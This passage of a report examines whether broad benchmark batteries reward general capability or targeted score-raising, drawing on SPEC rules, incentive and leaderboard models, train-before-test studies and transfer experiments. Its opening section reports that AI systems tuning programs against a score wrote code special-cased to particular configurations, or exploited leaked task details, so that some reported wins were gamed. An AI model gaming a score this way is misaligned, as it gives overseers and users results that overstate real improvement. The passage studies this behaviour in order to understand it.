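The 30 percent figure includes failures that weren't gaming and leaves out some gaming. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs contained code written specifically for it. These counted as successful transfers. Adding them to the 11 gamed failures makes 15 of the 53 wins, or 28 percent. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the leaked details, and removing the details eliminated all four cases. In one of them, GPT-5.5's program had been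 2.3 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration, but the new program it wrote without the leak was about a third slower than the original.

The percentages are rough. Gallego used one type of chip and mostly ran one search per task and model. An AI system did the first audit. A second AI grader agreed with it on the exact category in 15 of 21 cases, and on whether the case was gamed or benign in 18 of 21. The main pattern did hold up in one small check, where a repeat of Claude's search on the task with the parameter d produced almost the same slowdown on the held-out configuration, but through a different shortcut.

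The experiment supports the counterargument with good evidence that AI systems can automate targeting, and may do it unprompted when their only feedback is a score. Each search also produced a separate program for one task, much like the specialists behind the switch. However, 37 of the 53 wins transferred, so most of the automated work led to real improvements. They transferred only to another configuration of the same task, which is no evidence that the programs, or the models that wrote them, had become better at anything else.

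Gallego also proves a limit on gaming that works by naming individual configurations. Suppose a program names at most L configurations and can shift its score by at most σ on each, the measured set contains N randomly drawn configurations, and no configuration has a probability above μ. The expected overstatement is then at most

2σL√(μ/N).

With L = 128, N = 2,048 and μ = 0.00001, this is about 0.018σ. The limit is useful when configurations come from a huge range, such as 100,000 equally likely problem sizes, but it offers little protection when there are only a few standard values that a model can guess.

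A program can avoid this limit by grouping configurations, much as the specialists each handled a whole kind of task. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely configurations, naming individual ones inflated the score only about 2 percent as much as sorting them into ranges. A very long list of test configurations therefore gives less protection if a program can recognize broad groups of them.

### Replies to the counterargument

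One reply is that building specialists takes too much effort as the number of components grows. This assumes that most components need their own data and engineering, and that the effort for each stays high. These assumptions are weaker if components fall into a few kinds, or if an AI system can tune a program in 15 rounds. The effort must also be compared with what general improvement requires, and the next section uses formal models to do this.

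Another reply is that training one model on hundreds of different tasks may make it more capable, whatever the developer's motive. This assumes that the model applies what it learns on one task to others. A switch that sends each task to a separate specialist prevents this by design. The LLaMA-2 model that improved on 16 benchmarks also became worse at three tasks outside its training. A later section examines the broader evidence.

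Another reply is that evaluators can forbid optimizations that help only their benchmarks. SPEC has tried this for years. Under its 2017 rules, publishing a result meant claiming that the methods behind it "improve performance for a class of programs larger than" SPEC's own. SPEC admitted that it was sometimes hard to draw an exact line between a legitimate optimization that happened to help its benchmarks and one aimed only at them.

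SPEC CPU 2026, released in May, has more precise rules. *SPEC CPU* (2026), the paper that introduces it, acknowledges critics' complaint that some earlier programs were vulnerable to non-portable optimizations. SPEC now bans "benchmark specials", which are methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark that they don't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A method counts as a special if, for example, it is triggered by a SPEC file name or relies on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark. It is not a special if it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75 percent, based on the medians of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off. If a method meets both criteria or neither, SPEC uses more subjective ones.

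A similar rule for AI would need a stricter threshold. If improvement on one independent test were enough, LLaMA-2 trained on MMLU's training set would have passed because it improved on the Chinese reading test, even though its average score on the other 14 benchmarks fell.

Enforcement depends on people who have access and a reason to look for violations. SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, though it reviews results before publishing them on its site. The committee behind SPEC CPU includes competitors such as AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, according to SPEC (2026). Even so, SPEC flagged the Intel results only after thousands had been published and Intel had removed the optimization from its compiler.

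AI evaluators would find it harder to apply SPEC's test. A compiler engineer can switch off one optimization and run the program again, but measuring the effect of one batch of training data would usually require training another version of the model without it. Rivals who suspected targeting could not do this because they don't have the data.

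## Whether general improvement is the cheapest way to a high aggregate score

Premise 3 is that improving general capability is the cheapest way to a high aggregate score when a battery has enough components. If it is true, evaluators don't need to detect or forbid the targeting of single benchmarks, because developers will choose general improvement to save money. Testing the premise requires comparing the cost of raising many scores one at a time with the cost of raising them together.

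### The multitask problem

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a similar problem, which was how to pay someone who divides their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure some of the results better than others. If a school bases teachers' bonuses on arithmetic scores, for example, teachers will probably spend more time on arithmetic and less on essay writing, even when the school values both.

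Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted this problem to benchmarks. A designer decides how much each test item counts, and an AI laboratory decides how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and fine-tuning (further training on example tasks). The same mathematics applies if the items are the components of a battery. The scores are

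y = Aa + ε,

where a is the laboratory's effort on each activity, A is how much a unit of each activity raises each score, and ε is random noise. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, where C holds the cost coefficients, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last. The aggregate score is vᵀy, a sum of the scores weighted by v. The laboratory's best choice is then

a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv.

Here Aᵀv is how much one unit of each activity adds to the aggregate score. If the activities don't affect one another's costs, C⁻¹ divides that amount by the activity's cost coefficient. Effort on an activity therefore doubles if it adds twice as much to the aggregate, and halves if its cost coefficient doubles. Effects on unlisted tasks don't change how much effort each activity gets.

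### General training and specific tuning

The following example and its costs are invented for this report. The aggregate score is the mean of m component scores, and the developer values each point of the aggregate at 1. Doing x units of an activity costs (c/2)x², where c depends on the activity. A unit of general training adds one point to every component and to any task outside the battery, with c = 10. A unit of specific tuning adds one point to a single component, with c = 1.

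General training adds one point to the mean per unit, so the developer does 1/10 of a unit and gains 0.1 points. Specific tuning adds only 1/m points per unit, so the developer does 1/m units on each component. That raises the mean by 1/m² per component, or 1/m in total. General training's share of the gain is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 1/m) = m / (m + 10).

This is 9 percent with one component, 50 percent with 10 and 91 percent with 100. Premise 3 is well supported here, even though specific tuning costs a tenth as much per unit.

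However, general training adds 0.1 points in all three cases. Its share of the gain rises only because the developer does less specific tuning, so a broader battery doesn't by itself lead to a more capable model. It does lead to one if the developer has a fixed budget and spends what it saves. With the same total spending, the developer does about 3.2 times as much general training for a 100-component battery as for a single benchmark.

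The change is gradual because each additional unit of effort is assumed to cost more than the last. If every unit cost the same, raising the mean by one point would cost 10 through general training and m through specific tuning, where m is the number of components. The developer would then do only specific tuning if there were fewer than 10 components and only general training if there were more.

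### Tuning for the whole list at once

Suppose the developer can also do shared tuning, which raises every listed component by one point per unit but doesn't help with anything else. If shared tuning has c = 5, the developer does 1/5 of a unit and gains 0.2 points, however many components there are. General training still contributes 0.1 points, so its share of the total gain cannot exceed one third.

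| Components | General training's share, without shared tuning | General training's share, with shared tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 91% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 33% |

A broad battery protects against targeting benchmarks separately, but not against targeting that raises scores on many of them at once. If prices are constant, the result is even worse for premise 3, because the developer would do no general training, whatever the size of the battery.

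The one-third limit depends on the invented costs. The limit would be one half if shared tuning cost as much as general training, and 91 percent if it cost ten times as much. So the premise depends on whether developers can find cheap ways to raise a whole list of scores without improving much else.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) suggests that developers have raised some benchmark scores without a comparable general improvement. The study compared 56 models that had only been pretrained, some before November 2023 and some after. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU but had almost no lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

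Unlike MMLU, the standard versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag don't list the answer options. They check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. When they tested MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' 7-point lead shrank to less than 1 point. The newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions, and tuning for that one skill helps on every benchmark in a battery that uses the format.

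Developers can also tune for a whole list of benchmarks during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. It reports that selecting data for standard benchmarks produced top scores on them but weakened broader capabilities.

### Whether better weights would help

A designer might hope to discourage targeting by giving some components more weight than others. Haupt and colleagues derive the weights that maximize the social value of the improvements, after subtracting the laboratory's costs and a charge for the risk it takes:

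v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v* | The best weight for each item in the aggregate score |
| w | How much society values a point on each item |
| M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ | Improvability, or how much each score rises when the designer adds weight to an item |
| Σ | The variances and covariances of the noise in the scores |
| r | How strongly the laboratory dislikes risk |

For a single item of improvability x and noise variance s, the formula reduces to v* = xw/(x + rs). The item should get two thirds of the weight that its social value alone would suggest if x is twice rs, and one third if x is half rs. The designer reduces the weight of noisy items because a laboratory that dislikes risk needs a larger reward to invest in them. If the laboratory doesn't mind risk, the best weights are the social values.

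The formula doesn't protect unlisted tasks, because w covers only listed tasks. A point also counts the same whether it comes from a more capable model or from practice with the answer format.

Changing the weights doesn't help in this illustration either. General training and shared tuning raise the same components by the same amounts, so any new weights change the reward for both equally, and the developer still does twice as much shared tuning. Adding components that shared tuning can't raise would work better. Suppose shared tuning raises only half the components in a very large battery. The developer then does half as much of it, and each unit adds half as much to the mean, so its contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.05 points. General training's share of the gain rises from one third to two thirds. By this reasoning, a battery that varies its formats and graders is a better defense than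 one that only adds subjects.

Haupt and colleagues estimated social value, noise and improvability separately, using a standard collection of benchmarks that includes MMLU and HellaSwag, but did not combine the estimates into optimal weights. They based social value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Every mathematics question rated lower than at least one general-knowledge question on both measures. They estimated noise by comparing eight copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting points. After they adjusted for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU. All else equal, the formula would therefore give less weight to HellaSwag and to the mathematics questions.

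To estimate improvability, the study used versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for correct answers. For each of roughly 15,000 questions, it estimated how much extra training of each kind raised the probability of a correct answer, and converted the training into dollars. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50.3 percent of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35.4 percent, and pretraining on 14.3 percent. The median cost of improvement was 29 times as high for questions where pretraining was cheapest as for questions where fine-tuning was.

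Haupt and colleagues infer that weighting all questions equally would steer laboratories toward fine-tuning. If pretraining is the closest thing to general improvement, that would count against premise 3. But they priced each question as though the laboratory wanted to improve performance on that question alone. A single pretraining run can improve performance on thousands of questions, and premise 3 relies on this advantage. Their price for fine-tuning also includes the cost of generating the examples but not the cost of the computing power to train on them.

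The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, yet fine-tuning was the most efficient way to improve performance on an MMLU question about theories of public relations. The model probably learned little about public relations from these problems. It may have become better at answering test questions in general, which would be shared tuning, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

### Why leaderboard competition may not settle down

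Developers usually care about their rank as well as their score. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyze this competition as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed quality, which its rivals know but the evaluator doesn't, and decides how much to spend tuning it for the benchmark. The developer's payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of tuning.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose developer A's model scores 80 without tuning and developer B's scores 79. First place is worth $10 million more than second, and B could overtake A with $1 million of tuning. If neither tunes, B gains by spending the million. If A then tunes enough to stay ahead, B would have done better to spend nothing. But if B spends nothing, A has no reason to tune, and B can again overtake it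 for $1 million. Every combination of choices gives at least one developer a reason to change, so none is a Nash equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody tunes, and that it exists only if, for every pair of neighboring ranks, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. They argue that current benchmarks generally fail this condition for at least one pair, and so have no equilibrium, especially when the leading models have similar scores. The proof doesn't cover developers who choose their spending at random, so an equilibrium of that kind may still exist.

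They also prove that if the competition did settle, it would rank the models correctly. The main danger is therefore that it never settles and the leaderboard reflects whoever tuned most recently.

Breadth could slow this race by making overtaking take more effort. In the illustration, raising the mean of m benchmarks by one point through specific tuning alone takes m/2 units of effort, or 0.5 for a single benchmark and 50 for a battery of 100. Through shared tuning, it takes 2.5 units for a battery of any size.

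Random noise in the scores can also help, because a developer who tunes just enough to overtake a rival can't be sure of winning. Haupt and colleagues analyze two identical laboratories that compete for a prize with noisy scores. An equilibrium can exist if the noise is large enough relative to the prize. A bigger prize makes both laboratories work harder, but each still divides its effort among activities in the same proportions, so this kind of competition wouldn't change general training's share in the illustration.

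### Giving every model the same preparation

Chen and colleagues propose to stop the race with *tune-before-test*, in which the evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. This reduces the advantage of developers who had already tuned for the task. It also makes further tuning less worthwhile, because the evaluator's fine-tuning has already produced the easy gains. With enough of this shared fine-tuning, overtaking a competitor takes more effort than it is worth, so no developer tunes for the task and the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality.

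The proof requires tuning costs that rise at least in proportion to effort, and three conditions on the scores:

- With equal preparation, a better model scores higher.
- Extra preparation brings diminishing returns, and each model's score approaches a limit.
- The extra preparation that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

To check these conditions, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense pronoun resolution, using size as a stand-in for quality. The results fit all three conditions. Without common preparation, one of the smaller models could overtake the next larger one after 18 more training steps of eight examples each. After the evaluator trained every model for 3,000 steps, a model needed at least 384,668 more to overtake another. This figure is extrapolated from curves fitted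 to at most 3,000 steps of training, so its exact value means little, but the increase is very large.

Common preparation would also help in the illustration. If it made further shared tuning ten times as expensive, raising its c from 5 to 50, general training's maximum share would rise from 33 to 83 percent. However, the game assumes each model's quality is fixed, so it predicts that developers will stop tuning, but not that they will spend the savings on better models. It also leaves out noise and uncertainty about rivals. Finally, it defines quality by benchmark, so a model with the highest quality on one benchmark need not be best at unlisted tasks.

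### Evidence for equal preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already tested the effect of equal preparation by fine-tuning all 56 of their models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from benchmarks other than MMLU and, separately, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell from 7 points to half a point on MMLU, and from 19 points to half a point on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after the fine-tuning.

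They then reproduced the effect deliberately. Fine-tuned copies of the older models scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both groups the same further fine-tuning almost eliminated this lead. The multiple-choice training also removed the newer models' lead on the rewritten versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. One set of preparation data may therefore be enough for several components of a battery.

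Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the approach to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Altitude training gave runners an advantage, but the organizers didn't ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the same procedure on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 new models. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88 percent of model pairs in the same order on average, up from about 76 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

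Equal preparation also strengthened the general factor, raising the first principal component's share of the variance in scores from 70 percent to 86 percent. Unequal preparation had apparently obscured some of what the benchmarks had in common.

The 86 percent may largely reflect scale, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and the first component rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models, and including them could have lowered the agreement. There is better evidence that fine-tuning did not create the agreement. Among models without instruction tuning, rankings by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning correlated with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78.

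If rankings agree this well after equal preparation, evaluators need fewer benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that running fewer benchmarks could offset the compute needed for fine-tuning. Equal preparation could then replace some of a battery's breadth for ranking models.

### Practical obstacles

Fine-tuning every model for every component is expensive, and many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. An evaluator would struggle to use the method on the Intelligence Index because the leading models are proprietary and some of the tasks are long business projects.

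Equal preparation also doesn't quite measure what many customers want. It shows a model's potential, which matters to customers who plan to fine-tune it, but those who use the model as released benefit from the preparation its developer has already done. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without equal preparation. Chen and colleagues add that the method can make it hard to distinguish how well a model generalizes from how well it adapts during the evaluation.

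The choice of preparation data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percent depending on the dataset. An evaluator who picked one dataset could unintentionally favor some developers.

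Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practices on that example to learn the format, and the choice of example changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times and is rewarded when an answer matches the one it gives most often. The method therefore trains on the test questions without using their answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

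One study compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions led by about 27 percent on average in published results, but this lead virtually vanished when every model received the same preparation for the test. Versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still kept a consistent advantage. Equal preparation can therefore separate some lasting improvements from familiarity with the test, at least for small models whose weights are public.

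### Whether shared leaderboards make models alike

If every developer faces the same battery, they may all invest in the same abilities. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, examine when this would happen. In their game, developers divide their investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics, and each wants to maximize its weighted average chance of beating its rivals. Rewards rise gradually with improvement, rather than jumping between ranks as in the game that Chen and colleagues analyze, so an equilibrium exists if returns on investment diminish strongly enough.

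Developers who are as good as each other at turning investment into each ability can end up with identical models. If they have different strengths, they may specialize. In one example, each of two developers is four times as effective as the other at improving one of two equally weighted abilities. In equilibrium, each invests only in the ability it is better at improving. But in another example, two developers put their money into different activities and still produce models with almost the same balance of abilities.

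Raman and colleagues then examined ratings from LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. From July 2024, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth-ranked one by 66 percent. Developers still had different strengths. After adjusting for overall quality, Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed either above or below expectations in every quarter.

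Developers also improved more in the categories where they were furthest behind. Where the gap to the best rival was 10 points larger, the next release improved by about 4.8 points more. This pattern remained after Raman and colleagues controlled for a model's overall strength, and they found that measurement noise alone did not explain it. One would expect this pattern if developers work on their weak categories individually, which doesn't fit well with the idea that general improvement is the easiest way to raise an aggregate score. But general improvement could produce a similar pattern if it helps most where a model has the most left to learn. One also can't tell from the ratings whether a gain in coding came from better programming or from answers that voters happened to like, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the changes.

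## Whether training on many tasks helps with untested ones

If developers respond to a broad battery by training on everything in it, customers may still benefit, provided the training also makes models better at work the battery leaves out. Premise 4 is that whatever raises every listed component also raises performance on unlisted tasks. Researchers can test this by training models on some tasks and measuring them on others.

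What such a test proves depends on how different the two sets of tasks are. A model trained on short coding puzzles shows *near transfer* if it gets better at new puzzles of the same kind, and *far transfer* if it also gets better at another kind of task, such as translating contracts. Many experiments fall in between. Premise 4 requires fairly far transfer, since customers' tasks may look nothing like the listed ones.

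The effect of training on more tasks is also easy to confuse with the effect of training on more examples. A model trained on 100 tasks with 1,000 examples each has seen ten times as many examples as a model trained on 10 such tasks, and it may do better for that reason alone. A fair test of breadth changes the number of tasks while keeping the amount of training about the same.

### Early experiments with instruction tuning

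The first large tests, in 2021, used *instruction tuning*, or fine-tuning a model on many tasks whose prompts explain in ordinary language what to do. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues applied it to a Google model with 137 billion parameters and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test the model on a cluster, they trained a separate version without that cluster or any others that seemed too similar. This was far transfer by the standards of the time. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

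Wei and colleagues tested whether breadth mattered by holding out three task clusters and training on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not leveled off at seven. Models trained on more clusters did not train for longer, but they saw more distinct examples, so the experiment only partly separates the effect of breadth from that of the quantity of data.

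Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, held out four kinds of task from training. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times as large. They also compared versions trained on 39, 49 and 55 datasets. The added datasets covered most of the held-out tasks, which left five datasets for the comparison, all testing whether one sentence follows from another. The median score across different wordings of the prompt rose with each addition on all five, but this evidence for breadth comes from a single kind of task.

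Instruction tuning did not help every model. In the FLAN experiments, it improved held-out performance at 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. That would fit the results for LLaMA-2 7B, which got worse at three tasks outside the 16 benchmarks Zhou and colleagues trained it on. But T0 improved on held-out tasks even with 3 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues think this could be due to different pretraining or more varied prompts.

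Much of the improvement on held-out tasks may have come from learning to follow instructions. When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from FLAN's training data, or replaced them with the dataset's name, the model did much worse on held-out tasks, even though it had trained on the same datasets. FLAN also improved on only three of seven tasks phrased as sentences to complete, where an instruction adds little. Following instructions is a valuable general skill, but a model only has to learn it once. Developers now start with models that already have it, so these early gains probably overstate what adding more tasks would achieve today.

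### More tasks or more examples

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) separates breadth from quantity more clearly. It introduced 1,616 tasks, each with written instructions. The researchers trained models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others from categories excluded from training. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how much the model's text overlapped with a reference answer.

Adding more tasks helped up to 757 tasks, but adding more examples per task stopped helping after 64. If extra examples of the same tasks make no difference, then seeing more examples in total can't be the main reason a model trained on more tasks does better. Training on more tasks could even substitute for using a larger model. One model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 scored by the next larger version trained on 128 tasks.

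The improvement was roughly *log-linear*, meaning each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. Going from 10 tasks to 20 would help as much as going from 100 to 200, so returns diminish steadily, with no obvious point at which to stop. If developers trained on every component of a battery and the same pattern held, adding ten components to a battery of 10 would improve performance on tasks outside it about seven times as much as adding ten to a battery of 100.

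The largest model in this study scored 62.0 on the unseen tasks, compared with 30.2 before instruction tuning and 74.3 for a copy trained on the test tasks themselves. Broad training therefore achieved 72 percent of the gain from direct training. The low starting point weakens this as evidence for premise 4. Copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5, so the original model was hardly doing the tasks. As with FLAN, a large part of the gain probably came from learning to follow the prompt.

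Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, measured near and far transfer in the same experiment. They combined eight collections into nearly 2,000 tasks and tested a 30-billion-parameter model at three distances from its training:

- new questions from tasks it had trained on
- new tasks from familiar categories
- tasks from categories it had never seen

They trained versions on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, using the same number of training steps for each. Scores at the other two distances improved with more tasks, as premise 4 requires, while scores on familiar tasks did not change.

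The results were less clear when Iyer and colleagues increased the number of categories from 4 to 93. Performance on unseen categories improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, but tended to fall when it contained five examples. They point out that the first four categories already included 673 tasks, so the model was strong from the start. Google's Flan-PaLM, trained on about 1,800 tasks around the same time, made large gains on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not do as well on those benchmarks despite similar training, so training on many tasks does not guarantee a particular amount of transfer.

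Some of the apparent far transfer may also have come from familiar prompt formats, because a model can meet a new category of tasks written in a style it was trained on. Each of the eight collections had its own prompt style. When Iyer and colleagues increased the FLAN collection's share of the training data from 5 to 25 percent, scores rose significantly on unseen categories of tasks written in FLAN's style.

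### Matching pretraining data to benchmarks

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method that selects pretraining text by its similarity to benchmark examples. The method can also be used to compare narrow and broad targeting. The researchers kept the top-ranked tenth of a large collection of web text. They used two non-overlapping groups of benchmarks, one with ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and the other with 39 more.

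Choosing training text to target a single benchmark produced models with very uneven scores. When the researchers chose text for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the model had the best PIQA score of any in the comparison but scored only 27.0 on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Choosing text for MMLU instead raised that score to 53.0. For five of the ten benchmarks, targeting that benchmark alone gave a lower average across all ten than training on unselected text. Targeting all ten together gave a higher average than targeting any one of them.

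The next comparison used 7-billion-parameter models trained on ten times as much text. The third row is for DCLM-Baseline, an existing general-purpose filter that favors text resembling clear explanations and answers to questions.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the ten standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
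| Similar to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General-purpose filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model that targeted the ten standard benchmarks came first on those ten and last on the other 39, even though the ten cover knowledge, common sense and language understanding and could be considered a diverse battery. Targeting the ten therefore did less for unlisted tasks than the alternatives did. This doesn't mean that the targeting did harm, since all three models had the benefit of some kind of selection.

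The researchers then varied the number of target benchmarks, adding the 39 benchmarks in two different random orders and testing the resulting models on the ten standard benchmarks. Performance was flat from one target to five, then rose reliably as more were added. The amount of training text was the same throughout, so the improvement came from adding targets. A developer who trains for only a handful of benchmarks may therefore get little of the benefit described in premise 4.

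Even with all 39 targets, the model was only about as good as the one trained with the general-purpose filter. The choice of targets mattered at least as much as their number. In the shorter training runs, selecting text similar to one collection of mathematics exercises led to an average of 60.4 on the ten standard benchmarks, almost matching the 60.9 from targeting all 39 others. Selecting text similar to computer code from GitHub led to 52.3, which was worse than no selection. Targeting six such sources at once, including the mathematics exercises, led to 59.6, which was lower than targeting the mathematics exercises alone.

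Both groups consist of standard tests for pretrained models, so the experiment shows transfer to new benchmarks more than to new kinds of work. A leading developer might also match its data to benchmarks less closely than in this experiment. Small models did best with only the top 3 percent of the text, but much larger training runs did best with about 30 percent, which can include more text unrelated to any benchmark.

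### Development benchmarks and unseen ones

Even without a special ranking method, developers can target benchmarks during training by trying different data and keeping what scores well. The benchmarks they consult while making these choices are *development benchmarks*. A benchmark they run only after making all their choices is unseen, or held out. If a model beats its rivals by more on development benchmarks than on unseen ones, part of its lead is probably specific to those development benchmarks.

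Some early studies already separated the tasks used to make training choices from those used for the final test. Iyer and colleagues used 35 tasks to choose their training settings and kept 87 others for the final test. Sanh and colleagues chose the version of T0 that scored best on its training tasks, without using the held-out ones.

The table above shows roughly how large the gap can be. If the ten standard benchmarks are the development set, the model that targeted them leads the general-purpose filter by 1.7 points on those benchmarks and trails it by 2.1 points on unseen ones. A developer who looked only at the ten would choose the worse data for the unseen ones. The general-purpose filter is not a neutral baseline, because its designers chose it by repeatedly testing candidates against benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that most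 methods of choosing data have such implicit targets.

A developer's results for each training stage can show which abilities improved, but not whether the improvement would extend to unseen tests. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers gave extra weight to science, mathematics and code. They credit this emphasis for much of the improvement in those areas over the previous generation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report average scores before and after "midtraining", a short stage that added about 0.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to the first 5.9 trillion.

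| Average score | Before midtraining | After midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 |
| Multiple-choice science and mathematics | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Multiple-choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Question answering | 68.5 | 71.3 |

The mathematics score rose by 36 points, and the multiple-choice score for other subjects rose by 6. The smaller gain could be transfer from better reasoning, or it could come from useful knowledge or multiple-choice practice in the new data. Testing on benchmarks that were not used to choose the data, preferably in a different format, would help distinguish these explanations.

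### Reinforcement learning in many environments

Reinforcement learning takes place in *environments*, which give the model problems and check its solutions. One environment can often generate as many problems as researchers want, which makes breadth easier to study. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and in another it solves Sudoku puzzles. Whenever the model gets at least 90 percent of the hardest current problems right, the environment adds a harder level so that the model doesn't run out of things to learn.

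Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing. They trained each of four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments, keeping the rest of the setup the same. All four models did better on the held-out environments when trained on more of the others. A shortage of practice problems can't explain this, since even a single environment can supply unlimited problems. Of the experiments in this section, this one gives the cleanest evidence that breadth itself helps.

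The test environments were not very different from the training environments, though. All of them consist of self-contained problems whose answers a program can check. Zeng and colleagues also chose the 50 test environments at random from a list that includes closely related pairs, such as HamiltonianPath and HamiltonianPathExistence, which both concern routes that visit every point in a network. One of a pair could easily have been used for training and the other for testing.

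A second experiment tested transfer to six established benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. Zeng and colleagues started with a small model that had stopped improving on its original training data. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training with more than three times the computing power raised it by 0.49 points. None of the environments used data from the benchmarks, so this result is better evidence of far transfer. It is weaker evidence about breadth because the original data was also diverse, with about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science and other areas. The gain could have come from the new problems or the adjustable difficulty as much as from the number of environments.

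*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a model trained on 25,000 real programming contest problems with one trained on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. Both models trained on code, but the second did better on two mathematics benchmarks. The improvement therefore carried over to a fairly different kind of task, with less training data. However, the two sets of problems differed in origin as well as variety, so variety may not explain the result.

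*EnvScaler* (2026) uses programs to create environments in which models practice using software tools. Fine-tuning on examples from these environments raised the average scores of three models by 8.67, 4.29 and 11.57 points on three benchmarks for tool use. The two larger gains came on benchmarks that emphasize using several tools over a long exchange, which the models had also practiced in the environments. The gains therefore show transfer to new tests of a familiar skill. Because the comparison is between models with and without the extra training, it doesn't separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more data.

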